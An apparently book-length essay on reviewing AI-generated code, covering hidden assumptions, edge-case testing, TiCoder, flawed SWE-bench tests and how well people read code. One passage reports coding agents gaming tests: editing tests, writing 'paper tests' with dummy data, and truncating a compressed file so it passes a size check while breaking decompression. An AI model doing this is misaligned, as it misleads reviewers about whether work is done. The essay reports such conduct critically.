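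Even a very short program can make several unstated assumptions. In two-sum, a familiar interview exercise, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved it in seven lines, and Wu identifies four implicit assumptions in them. The function returns the positions of the two numbers, not the numbers themselves. It treats the first matching pair as the only one. If there is no pair, it returns an empty list. It stores the numbers it has already checked in a hash map, a lookup table that uses extra memory but avoids comparing every number with every other.

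Wu classes the hash map as a performance choice, but it can also change the program's answer and so meet the condition about observable behaviour. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and the target 5, the usual hash-map solution stops when it reaches 3, because it has already passed 2, and returns the positions of 2 and 3. A slower solution that first compares 1 with every later number returns the positions of 1 and 4. A reviewer who reads the record as a remark about speed would overlook this difference. Other performance choices change only running time or memory, and the definition leaves open whether these count as observable behaviour.

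### How well the extraction works

Wu tested AssumptionMiner on 180 Python tasks with 676 annotated assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The main score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's proposals that match an annotated assumption, and recall is the share of annotated assumptions that the system finds. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

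F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by proposing every possible assumption or only its highest-confidence ones. Among models that had no part in the annotation, a combination of two open models did best. It proposed 689 assumptions with a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816. A simple program that reads only the comments in the code scored 0.225.

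In this test, a proposal only has to be in the right category to count as a match. For example, "all values are integers" matches the annotation "the list is not empty" because both concern input validation. When Wu also required the description to name the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. By that standard, about 450 of the 689 proposals were right, and the system missed about a third of the annotated assumptions. Wu used another model to measure whether two descriptions were similar enough to match, and this measure agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

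The combined system also keeps only one record per category for each task. Two-sum has two assumptions about error policy, so at least one of them would be missing from the reviewer's list.

The wording of the question affected the results. On the 30 tasks that Wu wrote for the benchmark, a plain request to list assumptions reached an F1 of 0.41, while the prompt that asks for decisions and alternatives before the records reached 0.59. This is consistent with Wang and Zhang's tests of SatisFix, in which the direct question failed. A reviewer without a special tool can still ask for each decision with a realistic alternative, which takes one extra sentence.

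The scores should be read with caution. GPT-4o wrote the annotations, and two developers, one of them an author of the paper, checked only those for the 30 new tasks. They kept 109 of 111, but nobody checked the other 567, which cover 150 exercises from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections the models may have seen in training. The average solution is only about 11 lines long. The benchmark has just five security assumptions and eight about persistence, and the extractors were noticeably worse at finding these. In one case, a model's output included the assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, when the code had no expiry at all. All the tested models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

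Short exercises also depend little on facts about the outside world. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) describes Meir Lehman's 1980 distinction between programs that a specification defines completely and programs that mechanise a human activity. Two-sum is close to the first type, while the refund job belongs to the second. An assumption about how a payment provider treats repeated refunds doesn't clearly fit any of Wu's categories. The scores are therefore mainly evidence of how well the method finds design choices, and we don't know how well it would find domain assumptions.

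When Wu had AssumptionMiner revise one assumption in each program, it changed less code than the other methods. But 17% of its revised programs no longer compiled, while all of those from the other methods compiled. The most common cause was that changing one assumption broke code that depended on another. For instance, changing how a program stores passwords could leave in place error handling written for the old method.

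### Other methods, and a test with programmers

*HiddenLens* (2026) looks for hidden assumptions in written requirements. A model lists each assumption and the risk if it is wrong, then offers an analyst a ranked set of clarifications to choose from. This can be done before any code exists, but a reviewer of finished code needs to know which option the program implements, and the method can't show that.

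An agent that did not write the code can also look for unstated assumptions. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), an auditing agent starts with no memory of the work, runs the program and looks for unsafe assumptions among other faults. It sends clear errors back for repair and refers real ambiguities in the specification to a person. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a less formal version, used in a project where AI agents helped to prove a small operating system correct. The researchers had one agent write a status report, then started a new agent and asked it to explain the project, its problems and its plan. This often uncovered assumptions that had kept earlier agents from finishing a proof. The researchers found it hard to uncover assumptions already built into the code, which every new agent reads.

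A fresh agent can't reliably judge whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked agents whether finished implementations were correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time. Listing assumptions may well be easier, because the agent only has to describe a choice and someone else can judge it.

Wu's evaluation had no human reviewers, and he leaves it to future studies to test whether the records improve developers' decisions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with people. Aporia is a system that asks a programmer yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each. Fourteen participants each added one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using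 the same model for both. Afterwards, they described from memory what their program did.

When participants used Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described did not match the code, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia. One participant wrote that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the program let those users open the paper's PDF.

Kasibatla and colleagues also counted rules in the code that the participant had never mentioned. These are closer to implicit assumptions, because the participant may not have known there was a choice. There were 1.71 per participant with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, but with so few people, this difference could be due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that a record of decisions makes people's beliefs about a program more accurate, but only weak evidence that it leaves fewer choices unnoticed. It also tested questions,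 a list and tests together, for decisions that people made before the code existed, so the results may not apply to a reviewer who receives a finished change and a list of assumptions.

### Which assumptions a reviewer should see

Wu's benchmark has 3.8 assumptions for every 11 lines or so. If that rate held in larger programs, a 300-line change would contain more than a hundred, and even that list would be incomplete. The refund job also depends on all charges being in one currency, no two customers sharing an account, the computer's clock being right, and any number of other conditions.

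Wu argues that missing an assumption is worse than including a spurious one, because a developer can quickly reject the latter. That is reasonable for a seven-line function, but longer lists can overwhelm reviewers or lead them to miss important points. In the operating-system project, the agents' design document mentioned an important problem, but the researchers had not read the whole document because it contained so many irrelevant low-level details. They learned of the problem only when an agent had to decide whether the project was finished. Kasibatla and colleagues found in pilot studies that too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so Aporia shows five at a time. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends making the critical assumptions visible and attaching each to the claim it supports, without trying to record every background belief.

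This requires a rule for what is critical. An obvious one is expected cost, the probability that an assumption is wrong multiplied by the cost if it is. The following figures for one month of the refund job are invented.

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal charges to one customer belong to one order | 90% | 400 | 360 |
| A repeated refund call does no harm | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
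| Every charge in the list has settled | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Both charges for one order fall in the same month | 40% | 70 | 28 |
| The job may stop at the first failed refund | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Customers need no email about their refunds | 50% | 10 | 5 |

Rough estimates are still useful. The second assumption's estimate is almost seven times the third's, so the top two would rank above the rest even if some of the guesses were off by a factor of three or four, but the order of the next three means very little.

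Of the top two assumptions, the one about equal charges is almost certainly false, so the job needs a better rule, not further investigation. The one about repeated refunds is probably true, but spending ten minutes with the provider's documentation could prevent a loss of 1,000. If the agent then rewrites the job to compare order numbers, the job will issue far fewer refunds and a second run will cost less, so the reviewer should redo the ranking after a major change.

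Cy's missing refund ranks fourth, which shows a weakness of counting only the shop's money. Cy is owed 35 and may never find out. If the owner cares more about that than about giving away 35 by mistake, the cost column has to include Cy's loss.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. In the project described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, the clearest failures were in things the operator could not see directly, such as backups and automated recovery. This was a single project, but the reason applies more widely, since people rarely check a backup until they need it. Later work can also add to the harm. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. After an uncaught mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The study counted failed hidden tests as mistakes, not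 unstated assumptions, but later code can build on a wrong assumption in the same way.

It is less clear who should supply the numbers. The severity in an AssumptionMiner record is a model's estimate of importance, which the developer can override, and Wu did not test its accuracy. The confidence refers to whether the model extracted the assumption correctly, not whether the assumption is true. An agent has no good way of knowing how many of the shop's customers buy two tickets at the same price, but the owner probably knows. I would therefore have the agent describe the consequences of each assumption and leave the probabilities to someone who knows the business.

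*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) suggests a different rule, which needs no probabilities. Teams name the types of choice an agent must not make alone and tell it to stop and ask whenever a task involves one. This rule suits rare disasters better, because a small error in their estimated probability can change the ranking completely. A weak method of storing passwords, for example, should reach a reviewer however unlikely an attack seems. For the refund job, the owner might name every choice that affects who receives money. That would cover every row of the table except the one about email, so the owner would still have to decide which of the five to look at first.

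## Edge cases, and the tests and examples that expose them

The owner of the ticket shop may struggle to estimate how often an assumption about dates will fail, but can immediately say whether Cy should get his 35 back. Concrete cases are easier to judge than general rules, but the ones that matter are hard to find.

A reviewer who finds an edge case, an input or situation at or beyond the ordinary limits, has to work out which of three situations it belongs to:

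- The specification covers the case, and the code gets it wrong. The refund function compares `charge.time.month` with `today.month` and ignores the year. If the list goes back more than a year, a charge from last December counts as a charge from "this month." The request clearly rules this out, so the agent can correct the code without asking anyone.
- The specification is silent. Cy's two charges fall on either side of midnight at the end of November, and the request to refund customers "charged twice this month" doesn't say whether both have to fall within the month. Only the owner can decide.
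- An assumption excludes the case. Suppose the payment provider's list covers only the last 90 days. The missing year then does no harm, and a programmer could defend the code on that ground. The reviewer has to check that the list really stops at 90 days and ask what would happen if someone later loaded an older one.

The missing year is on this list twice because the code alone doesn't determine whether it is a mistake. Whether the function counts as correct also depends on which specification we use. The one we derived earlier from the finished code mentioned only month numbers. The function meets that specification even when the charges span ten years, because a specification derived from code inherits the code's mistakes.

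### Why a missing case is hard to see

A diff doesn't show a reviewer which cases the agent forgot. The condition `charge.time.month != today.month` is valid Python and reads much like the request, but it ignores the year. To notice the fault, the reviewer has to imagine running the program in December on a charge from the previous December, and nothing in the diff suggests that case. The diff also omits unchanged code, such as the program that compiles the list of charges, so it doesn't show whether the list goes back that far.

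Coverage tools don't solve this problem. They report which lines ran during testing, so they can reveal code that no test has run, but not code that the agent should have written and didn't. Ana's two charges and any single charge from November are enough to run every line of the refund function, so a test suite could reach 100% coverage without including Ben or Cy.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked agents to extend an interpreter so that the statement `a[::-1] = [50, 30, 10]` would fill the array `a` from back to front. One agent wrote a loop that copies the new values into the array one at a time. This works for the statement above, but `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the array, makes the loop overwrite values that it still has to read. If `a` is [1, 2, 3], the result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The task's own tests used only separate lists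 of new values, so the code passed. Each line of the loop is reasonable, but the code should have copied the old values first.

### Boundaries and properties

Boundary-value analysis is a systematic way to look for edge cases. A tester lists the points where a program's behaviour should change, then tests inputs just before, at and just after each one. For the refund job in December, one such point is midnight at the start of 1 December. The rule concerns pairs of charges, so the tester has to vary the times of both charges around that point. In the following table, both charges are for the same order.

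| First charge | Second charge | What the function refunds | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November, 23:58 | 30 November, 23:59 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 November, 23:59 | 1 December, 00:00 | Nothing | The second charge |
| 1 December, 00:00 | 1 December, 00:01 | The second charge | The second charge |

The middle row is Cy's case with the second charge moved a minute earlier, to exactly midnight. Tests with single charges on either side of midnight would have missed it, because the function assigns each charge to the right month. Working through the boundary also raises the question, not asked so far, of whose midnight counts if the provider records times in another time zone.

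This method does not find the missing year, because last December is nowhere near the boundary. Property-based testing can find it. A person states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates many random inputs in search of one that violates it. For the refund job, the property could be that every refunded charge dates from the current month of the current year:

```python
for charge in refunded:
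    assert charge.time.year == today.year
    assert charge.time.month == today.month
```

Suppose the tool generates lists with a few customers, a few amounts and dates from the last three years. Before long, one list will contain two equal charges to the same customer in an earlier December. The function refunds the second, which violates the property. Most such tools then remove everything that isn't needed to reproduce the failure, so the reviewer sees just those two charges. The reviewer only had to write down what "this month" means to find this bug, without thinking of last December.

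The property misses the errors in both Ben's and Cy's refunds. Ben's unearned refund is for a charge from the right month, so the property allows it. Cy's missing refund also passes because the property limits which charges the function may refund but doesn't require it to refund any. Whoever sets up the tool can also repeat the assumption that caused the fault. For example, if the tool draws random dates only from the current year, it will never find the fault.

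*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) calls AI exceptionally good at identifying edge cases that people miss, and recommends asking it for boundary conditions, malformed inputs and extreme values. This advice is based on experience, and the paper does not measure how many cases the models find. A model can also suggest an input like Cy's without information about what the owner wants to happen.

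### Finding inputs on which programs disagree

Boundary-value analysis needs a known boundary, and property-based testing needs a known property. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, needs neither. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced it, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it with programmers. It works as follows:

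1. A language model writes several programs from one request, along with several tests. Each test consists of an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right, wrong or undefined. Undefined means that the program was never supposed to handle that input.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

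To measure how evenly a test *t* divides the programs, TiCoder counts those that pass it (*p*) and those that fail it (*f*):

score(*t*) = min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all programs agree. An even split is best because either answer then removes half of the programs.

Suppose an agent writes three programs for the refund job. The first is the original function. The other two use an order number stored with each charge.

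| The program refunds a charge if an earlier charge has | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same customer and amount, and both fall in this month | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The same order, and both fall in this month | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The same order, and the later one falls in this month | 20 | 0 | 35 |

The owner would probably think of Ana's case first, but it doesn't help to choose between the programs, because all three refund her 20. The tests "Ben gets 20" and "Cy gets 35" each pass on one program and fail on two, so each scores 1/2. If the owner rejects the refund for Ben, TiCoder discards the first program. If the owner then accepts the refund for Cy, only the third remains. It takes both cases to separate all three programs, and the owner never has to read any code.

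A test that splits the programs evenly isn't guaranteed to make a useful question. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a task for which a model wrote 80 different programs. The top-ranked test checked what they returned for an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the count, so the test's score was 8/11, or 0.73. The task's reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined," and TiCoder couldn't use that answer to discard any programs. A reviewer might still want to know that most of the programs crash on an empty list, especially if nobody has checked that the list is never empty.

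### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three small tasks from MBPP. For each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five. Each participant used a different assistant for each task.

| What the assistant did first | Correct judgements | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs at once | 40% | 45 |
| Asked whether two tests were right | 84% | 28 |
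| Asked for the correct output on two inputs | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% was not. Both forms of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load, and neither significantly changed the time participants took.

The conditions favoured TiCoder. Fakhoury and colleagues chose the programs and tests so that correct answers would always remove one or two of the incorrect programs, and part of the gain may come from having fewer programs to compare. The researchers also answered participants' questions about each task, to imitate users who know what they want. The result is therefore good evidence that examples help people recognise a program that matches a clear intent, but weak evidence about people who are still undecided. Lahiri later called the participants 15 professional developers, but the study lists six people from industry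 and nine from academia, so they were less typical of working developers than that description implies.

One task shows why it matters how a question is asked. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. All the participants who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. The assistant then discarded the correct program, so those participants could no longer choose it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. Participants did reject wrong outputs in another task, so they were not agreeing with everything. Still, a reviewer who gets a list of examples from an agent would do well to work out a few of the answers before looking at the agent's.

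### When all the programs share an assumption

Suppose all three refund programs also compare month numbers without years. Last December the shop charged a customer, Dee, twice for one order and refunded her a week later. If the list goes back that far, all three programs will refund her again this December. Because they all give the same result for Dee, TiCoder would never prompt the owner about her. It wouldn't prompt the owner about pending charges either, because none of the programs checks for them.

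Systems such as ClarifyGPT, which asks users questions, and SpecFix, which repairs task descriptions, rely on disagreement between generated programs to detect an unclear request. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often programs agree but are wrong. They took MBPP tasks whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had each of three models write ten programs per task. For 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. Even with the original descriptions, this happened for at least 10% of tasks.

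In one of the original tasks, the program has to return the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest integer. A person could easily have read the description the same way.

The high end of the range needs a caveat, because when a description contradicts itself, the benchmark accepts only one resolution and a model has no way to determine which. For GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, the rate was 50% with contradictory descriptions and 23% with ambiguous ones. The tasks were also small, and the models are no longer the strongest available. But even 23% is a serious gap in a method meant to detect unclear requests.

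Writing more programs helps only up to a point. If each new program has a probability *ε* of following a different reading, the probability that *k* programs all miss that reading is

(1 − *ε*)^*k*

With *ε* = 10% and *k* = 10, this is about 35%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that a model would have to write 300 programs per task to show with 95% confidence that the chance of another reading is below 1%. For the 378 tasks in this version of MBPP, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten programs each. Even 300 identical programs would only show that the model almost always follows one reading, and the owner might still want another.

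In a further experiment, GPT-4.1-mini generated a question whenever its programs disagreed, and a second model with access to the intended program answered. This raised the share of correct solutions on the ambiguous tasks from 36% to 51%, well below the 76% it reached with the original descriptions. Each conversation ended when all the programs agreed, but they were right only about half the time. The questions came from differences between the programs, and two wrong programs may differ only in a minor detail. Once an answer settled that detail, the programs agreed and the questions stopped.

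Lists of assumptions could reduce this problem. Each record in Wu's AssumptionMiner names a realistic alternative, so an agent could write a program for each one and look for an input on which its output differs from the original's, rather than relying on chance to produce the variation. If "months are compared without years" is listed as an assumption, a program that also compares years will give a different result for Dee, and the owner will get a question about her. But this depends on the list being complete, and a model that leaves the year out of the code may also leave it out of the list.

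### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows that the program produced the expected output for one input. Ana's case passes on three programs that follow different rules, so a reviewer can't tell from it which rule a program follows. A passing test also doesn't show whether the expected output is right, which depends on who chose it.

Suppose the agent that wrote the original refund function also wrote two tests for it. In one, a customer pays 20 on 5 December and again on 9 December, and the test expects one refund. In the other, the shop charges a customer 35 on 30 November and again on 1 December, and the test expects no refund. Both tests pass, but they are Ben's and Cy's cases with the wrong expected results. The agent used the same interpretation for the code and the tests, so their agreement is no evidence that the interpretation is right. The tests can also do harm later, because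 a programmer who corrects Cy's refund will see a test fail and may undo the correction.

A reviewer can read the same two tests as a description of what the program does in specific situations. The owner can object to either result without knowing any Python. Unlike a prose description, the tests can also be run by anyone to confirm that the program behaves as described. But no list of examples determines a general rule. A reviewer who sees only that all tests passed gets none of these benefits, and a later section discusses how far reviewers rely on that result.

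Tests often leave out external systems as well. To avoid sending customers real money during a test, the agent would replace `refund` with a stand-in that records each call and accepts every refund. Tests that use the stand-in can't show what happens when the provider rejects a refund or receives the same one twice, although some of the job's most important assumptions were about these cases.

An agent told to make the tests pass may also change the tests or exploit them. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that models often modify tests without solving the problem, or write "paper tests" that pass only because they rely on invented data or dummy functions. Yao and colleagues describe a task whose tests required one compressed file to be smaller than another. An agent's code cut off the end of the first file whenever it was too long, which made it small enough to pass but impossible to decompress.

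Reviewers can check for some of this by running the new tests on the old code. A test that passes without the change doesn't show that the change works. Reviewers can also introduce a deliberate mistake, such as removing the customer from the refund function's comparison, and see whether any test fails.

### Tests that misstate the task

Human experts can also write tests that misstate a task. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks. Each gives an agent a real GitHub issue and an old version of the project. The agent's change then has to pass hidden tests from the pull request in which human developers fixed the issue. Three experts reviewed every task to check that it was clear and its tests were fair.

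OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers examined each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The audit covered only these tasks, so the figure does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, but even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

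In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to add type hints to the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not request. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in one function. The task description included only one, but the tests covered all three.

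OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The problems included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

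A result can also be correct for the wrong reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The people who wrote these tests had often discussed the change with the project's maintainers first, and OpenAI notes that they wrote tests to validate one specific solution. Such a test can be adequate for the people in the discussion and still mislead someone who has only the issue. Reviewers of generated code should therefore compare a failing test with the request before they conclude that the program is wrong.

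### How often passing code misses a requirement

The opposite error, a program that passes its tests but doesn't do what the task requires, is more dangerous for a reviewer because it raises no alarm. TestJack, the system built by Yao and colleagues, looks for such programs. It accepts a new test as proof of a fault only if three conditions hold:

- The test checks something that the task description requires.
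- The benchmark's reference solution passes the test.
- The program under examination fails it.

Yao and colleagues used two agents to test 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and were written by models from 2026. The first agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reads the program, compares it with the description and writes tests. The second rejects tests that require more than the description does.

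| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Share that violates a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied most of the solutions. DeepSWE did this badly even though its tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests from pull requests. The low rate for SWE-bench Verified may be due to memorization rather than good tests. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the benchmark's reference solutions from memory, and a model that remembers the original fix may also reproduce how it handles edge cases.

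These figures are the best recent evidence on edge cases in generated code, but they don't count edge cases separately. The 34.4% includes overlooked cases like the reversed array, code that exploits the tests, and other unmet requirements. Neither Yao and colleagues nor OpenAI asked the projects' maintainers whether they would merge the solutions. Maintainers would apply a different standard, because they also consider factors such as design and readability, and may accept a change that fails in a rare case.

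The figures also depend on what counts as a requirement. One task asked for output to a named file but didn't say what to do when the file name contained a colon, and many solutions didn't support such names. When a description omits a requirement, TestJack attributes the failure to the description if more than half of the models usually miss that requirement, and to the program otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may all misread a clear task in the same way, so this rule has the same weakness as TiCoder.

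This judgement changes many of TestJack's verdicts. A simplified version examines a few solutions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others, without judging each new failure. On three benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 solutions, while the full version rejected 1,265 and confirmed only about half of the simplified version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions.

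They also compared tests written before and after looking at particular solutions. When an agent used only the description, the existing tests and the reference solution, its new tests caught 13.4% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected. Adding tests based on a few of the solutions raised this to 72.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the second method, because the full audit also starts from actual solutions, but the difference is still large enough to suggest that reviewers should write some of their tests after reading the program. For example, few people would think to test last December's charges after reading only the owner's one-sentence request, but the line that compares `charge.time.month` with `today.month` makes that test a natural one to try.

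## Source code: a full account of behaviour without the reasons

The main advantage of source code is completeness. Together with its libraries, data and runtime environment, the code determines what the program does with every input, including inputs nobody thought of. Suppose the shop charges a customer the same amount three times in December. The request mentions only customers charged twice, and no example so far covers three charges, but a patient reader can work out from the refund function that the customer gets two refunds.

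### What the code leaves out

A reviewer can't tell from the function what it is for. If the owner wants to stop customers from disputing payments with their banks, missing Cy is the worse mistake, because he may well complain. If she wants her accounts to be right, Ben's unearned refund matters as much. A reviewer choosing between two imperfect rules needs to know which of these goals the owner cares about.

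The code also leaves out rejected alternatives, so a reader cannot tell whether matching on amount was deliberate or accidental. Suppose each charge has an order number field that is blank for tickets sold at the door, so the agent matched on amount instead. A reviewer who thinks the choice was accidental and replaces the amount with the order number will make any two door purchases by the same customer look like one order.

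The opposite mistake is to see a decision where there was none. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave programmers a function written by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that was supposed to find a path through a grid. It contained the fixed numbers 1, 2 and 3. One participant thought they must have a special meaning, then realised that Copilot had copied the example output into the code.

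Source code doesn't show requirements that nobody implemented. The shop's accountant may need a list of the month's refunds, which the function doesn't produce, but a reader who doesn't know about the accountant has no reason to notice that it's missing. The code also doesn't contain facts about the outside world, such as how many customers buy two tickets at the same price.

Programmers can put some of this into comments and names, but these can be as wrong as any other prose. Python ignores comments, and a function called `refund_double_charges` would still run if it refunded everybody.

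### Can a reviewer trust only the code?

That last point is the start of an argument for ignoring everything except the code:

1. Prose about a program can be false. An agent could describe the refund job as "refunds duplicate payments for the same order" while the function compares amounts.
2. The computer runs the code, not the description.
3. Therefore, a reviewer who wants to know what the program will do should read the code.

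Both premises are true, so the code is the final authority on behaviour. If the description of Ben's case differs from the code, he gets the result the code produces. But the conclusion follows only if people can read all the code, the code in front of them contains everything its behaviour depends on, and behaviour is all they need to know.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that 75% of the developers in its trial said they read every line of AI-generated code. When working with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That was manageable with the tools of early 2025, but developers probably couldn't keep reading every line if the amount of generated code grew tenfold and the number of reviewers stayed the same.

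A defender of the argument could reply that reviewers should read only the important parts, such as anything that moves money. This is sensible advice, but reviewers have to know which parts those are before reading them. They usually have to rely on a description, a list of changed files or some other source that, under the argument, they should ignore.

Behaviour also depends on things outside the diff. In the refund function, `charge.customer` could be an account number or an object that the shop's database library creates afresh for each charge, and the function's code would be the same either way. Unless the library specifies otherwise, Python treats two such objects as different even when they describe the same person. Ana's two charges would then seem to belong to different customers, and the function would refund nobody.

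A reviewer could find the problem by reading the library's code, but they can't inspect the payment provider's servers or next month's list of charges. Similarly, the Ariane 5 software failed on a trajectory that was not in its source code.

Finally, the code does not show what the program was intended to do. The shop's owner can check the program's behaviour against what she wants if she reads Python and has already decided how it should treat customers like Ben. But a reviewer who did not write the request has nothing to compare the behaviour with.

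A survey suggests that reviewers want reasons even when behaviour should not be in question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a revision without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. AI authorship lowered their willingness most for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI's revision lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher. The true effect of authorship may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

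The code can therefore settle a disagreement about what a program does, provided people also know what it runs with, but they need another source to settle what it should do.

### Dijkstra's case against natural-language programming

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defended formal text for a different reason. In his late-1970s note "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'" (EWD667), he answered people who hoped to avoid the effort of being exact by instructing computers in their native language.

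Dijkstra doubted that programming in natural language would save work. If the machine has to figure out what people mean, both sides have to do more to understand each other, and the total effort may grow. He also thought formal notation helps the person using it, because a few simple rules determine which steps are legitimate and exclude much of the nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. As evidence, he pointed to mathematics, which he said stagnated while people did it in words and pictures and advanced when they adopted symbols.

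Part of this argument is out of date. Dijkstra expected machines that accept ordinary language to be extremely difficult to build and use, but people now instruct coding agents that way every day. Agents still produce formal text, since they translate English into a programming language and the computer runs the result. But the benefits Dijkstra described go to people who work with the formal text, so an owner who writes one sentence and never opens the code doesn't get them.

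A better reply to Dijkstra is that ordinary language can be precise enough if someone supplies the detail. In SWE-Clar, agents passed far more tasks when given complete requirements than when given only the client's initial request. This weakens Dijkstra's objection to ordinary language, but not his point about the work involved, because someone still had to decide what the complete requirements were.

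Formal notation also offers less protection than readers might infer from his argument. Python rejects a missing bracket, but it accepts a refund function that precisely states the wrong rule and gives Ben his money back.

### How well people read generated code

Even when the code determines the answer, a reader has to work it out. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. In each of five tasks, a student read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. The student then read code for the same problem, written by the 2023 model Code Llama, and predicted what that code would return. Half of the programs were faulty.

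Students got all three predictions right for 59.3% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. One description asked for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. Given "dog" and "cat", the function should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog" and "cat".

Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. They had apparently reasoned about the intended function instead of the one on the screen, even though the researchers had warned them about bugs. Only three students said they had done this. Many participants didn't know the Python features in the programs, so we can't infer much about professionals from the low scores. But experienced reviewers could make the same mistake. Someone who has just read "this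 month" in the owner's request may see a comparison of months and assume it also checks the year.

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that review gives people no objective check on their understanding. A programmer who misunderstands unfamiliar code will usually fail to change it successfully, but a reviewer who misunderstands a change that passed its tests can approve it without ever discovering the misunderstanding. He supports this with psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines, but he does not test the effect on code.

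*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found that participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The study varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether its label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no clear sign that it changed the effect of complexity.

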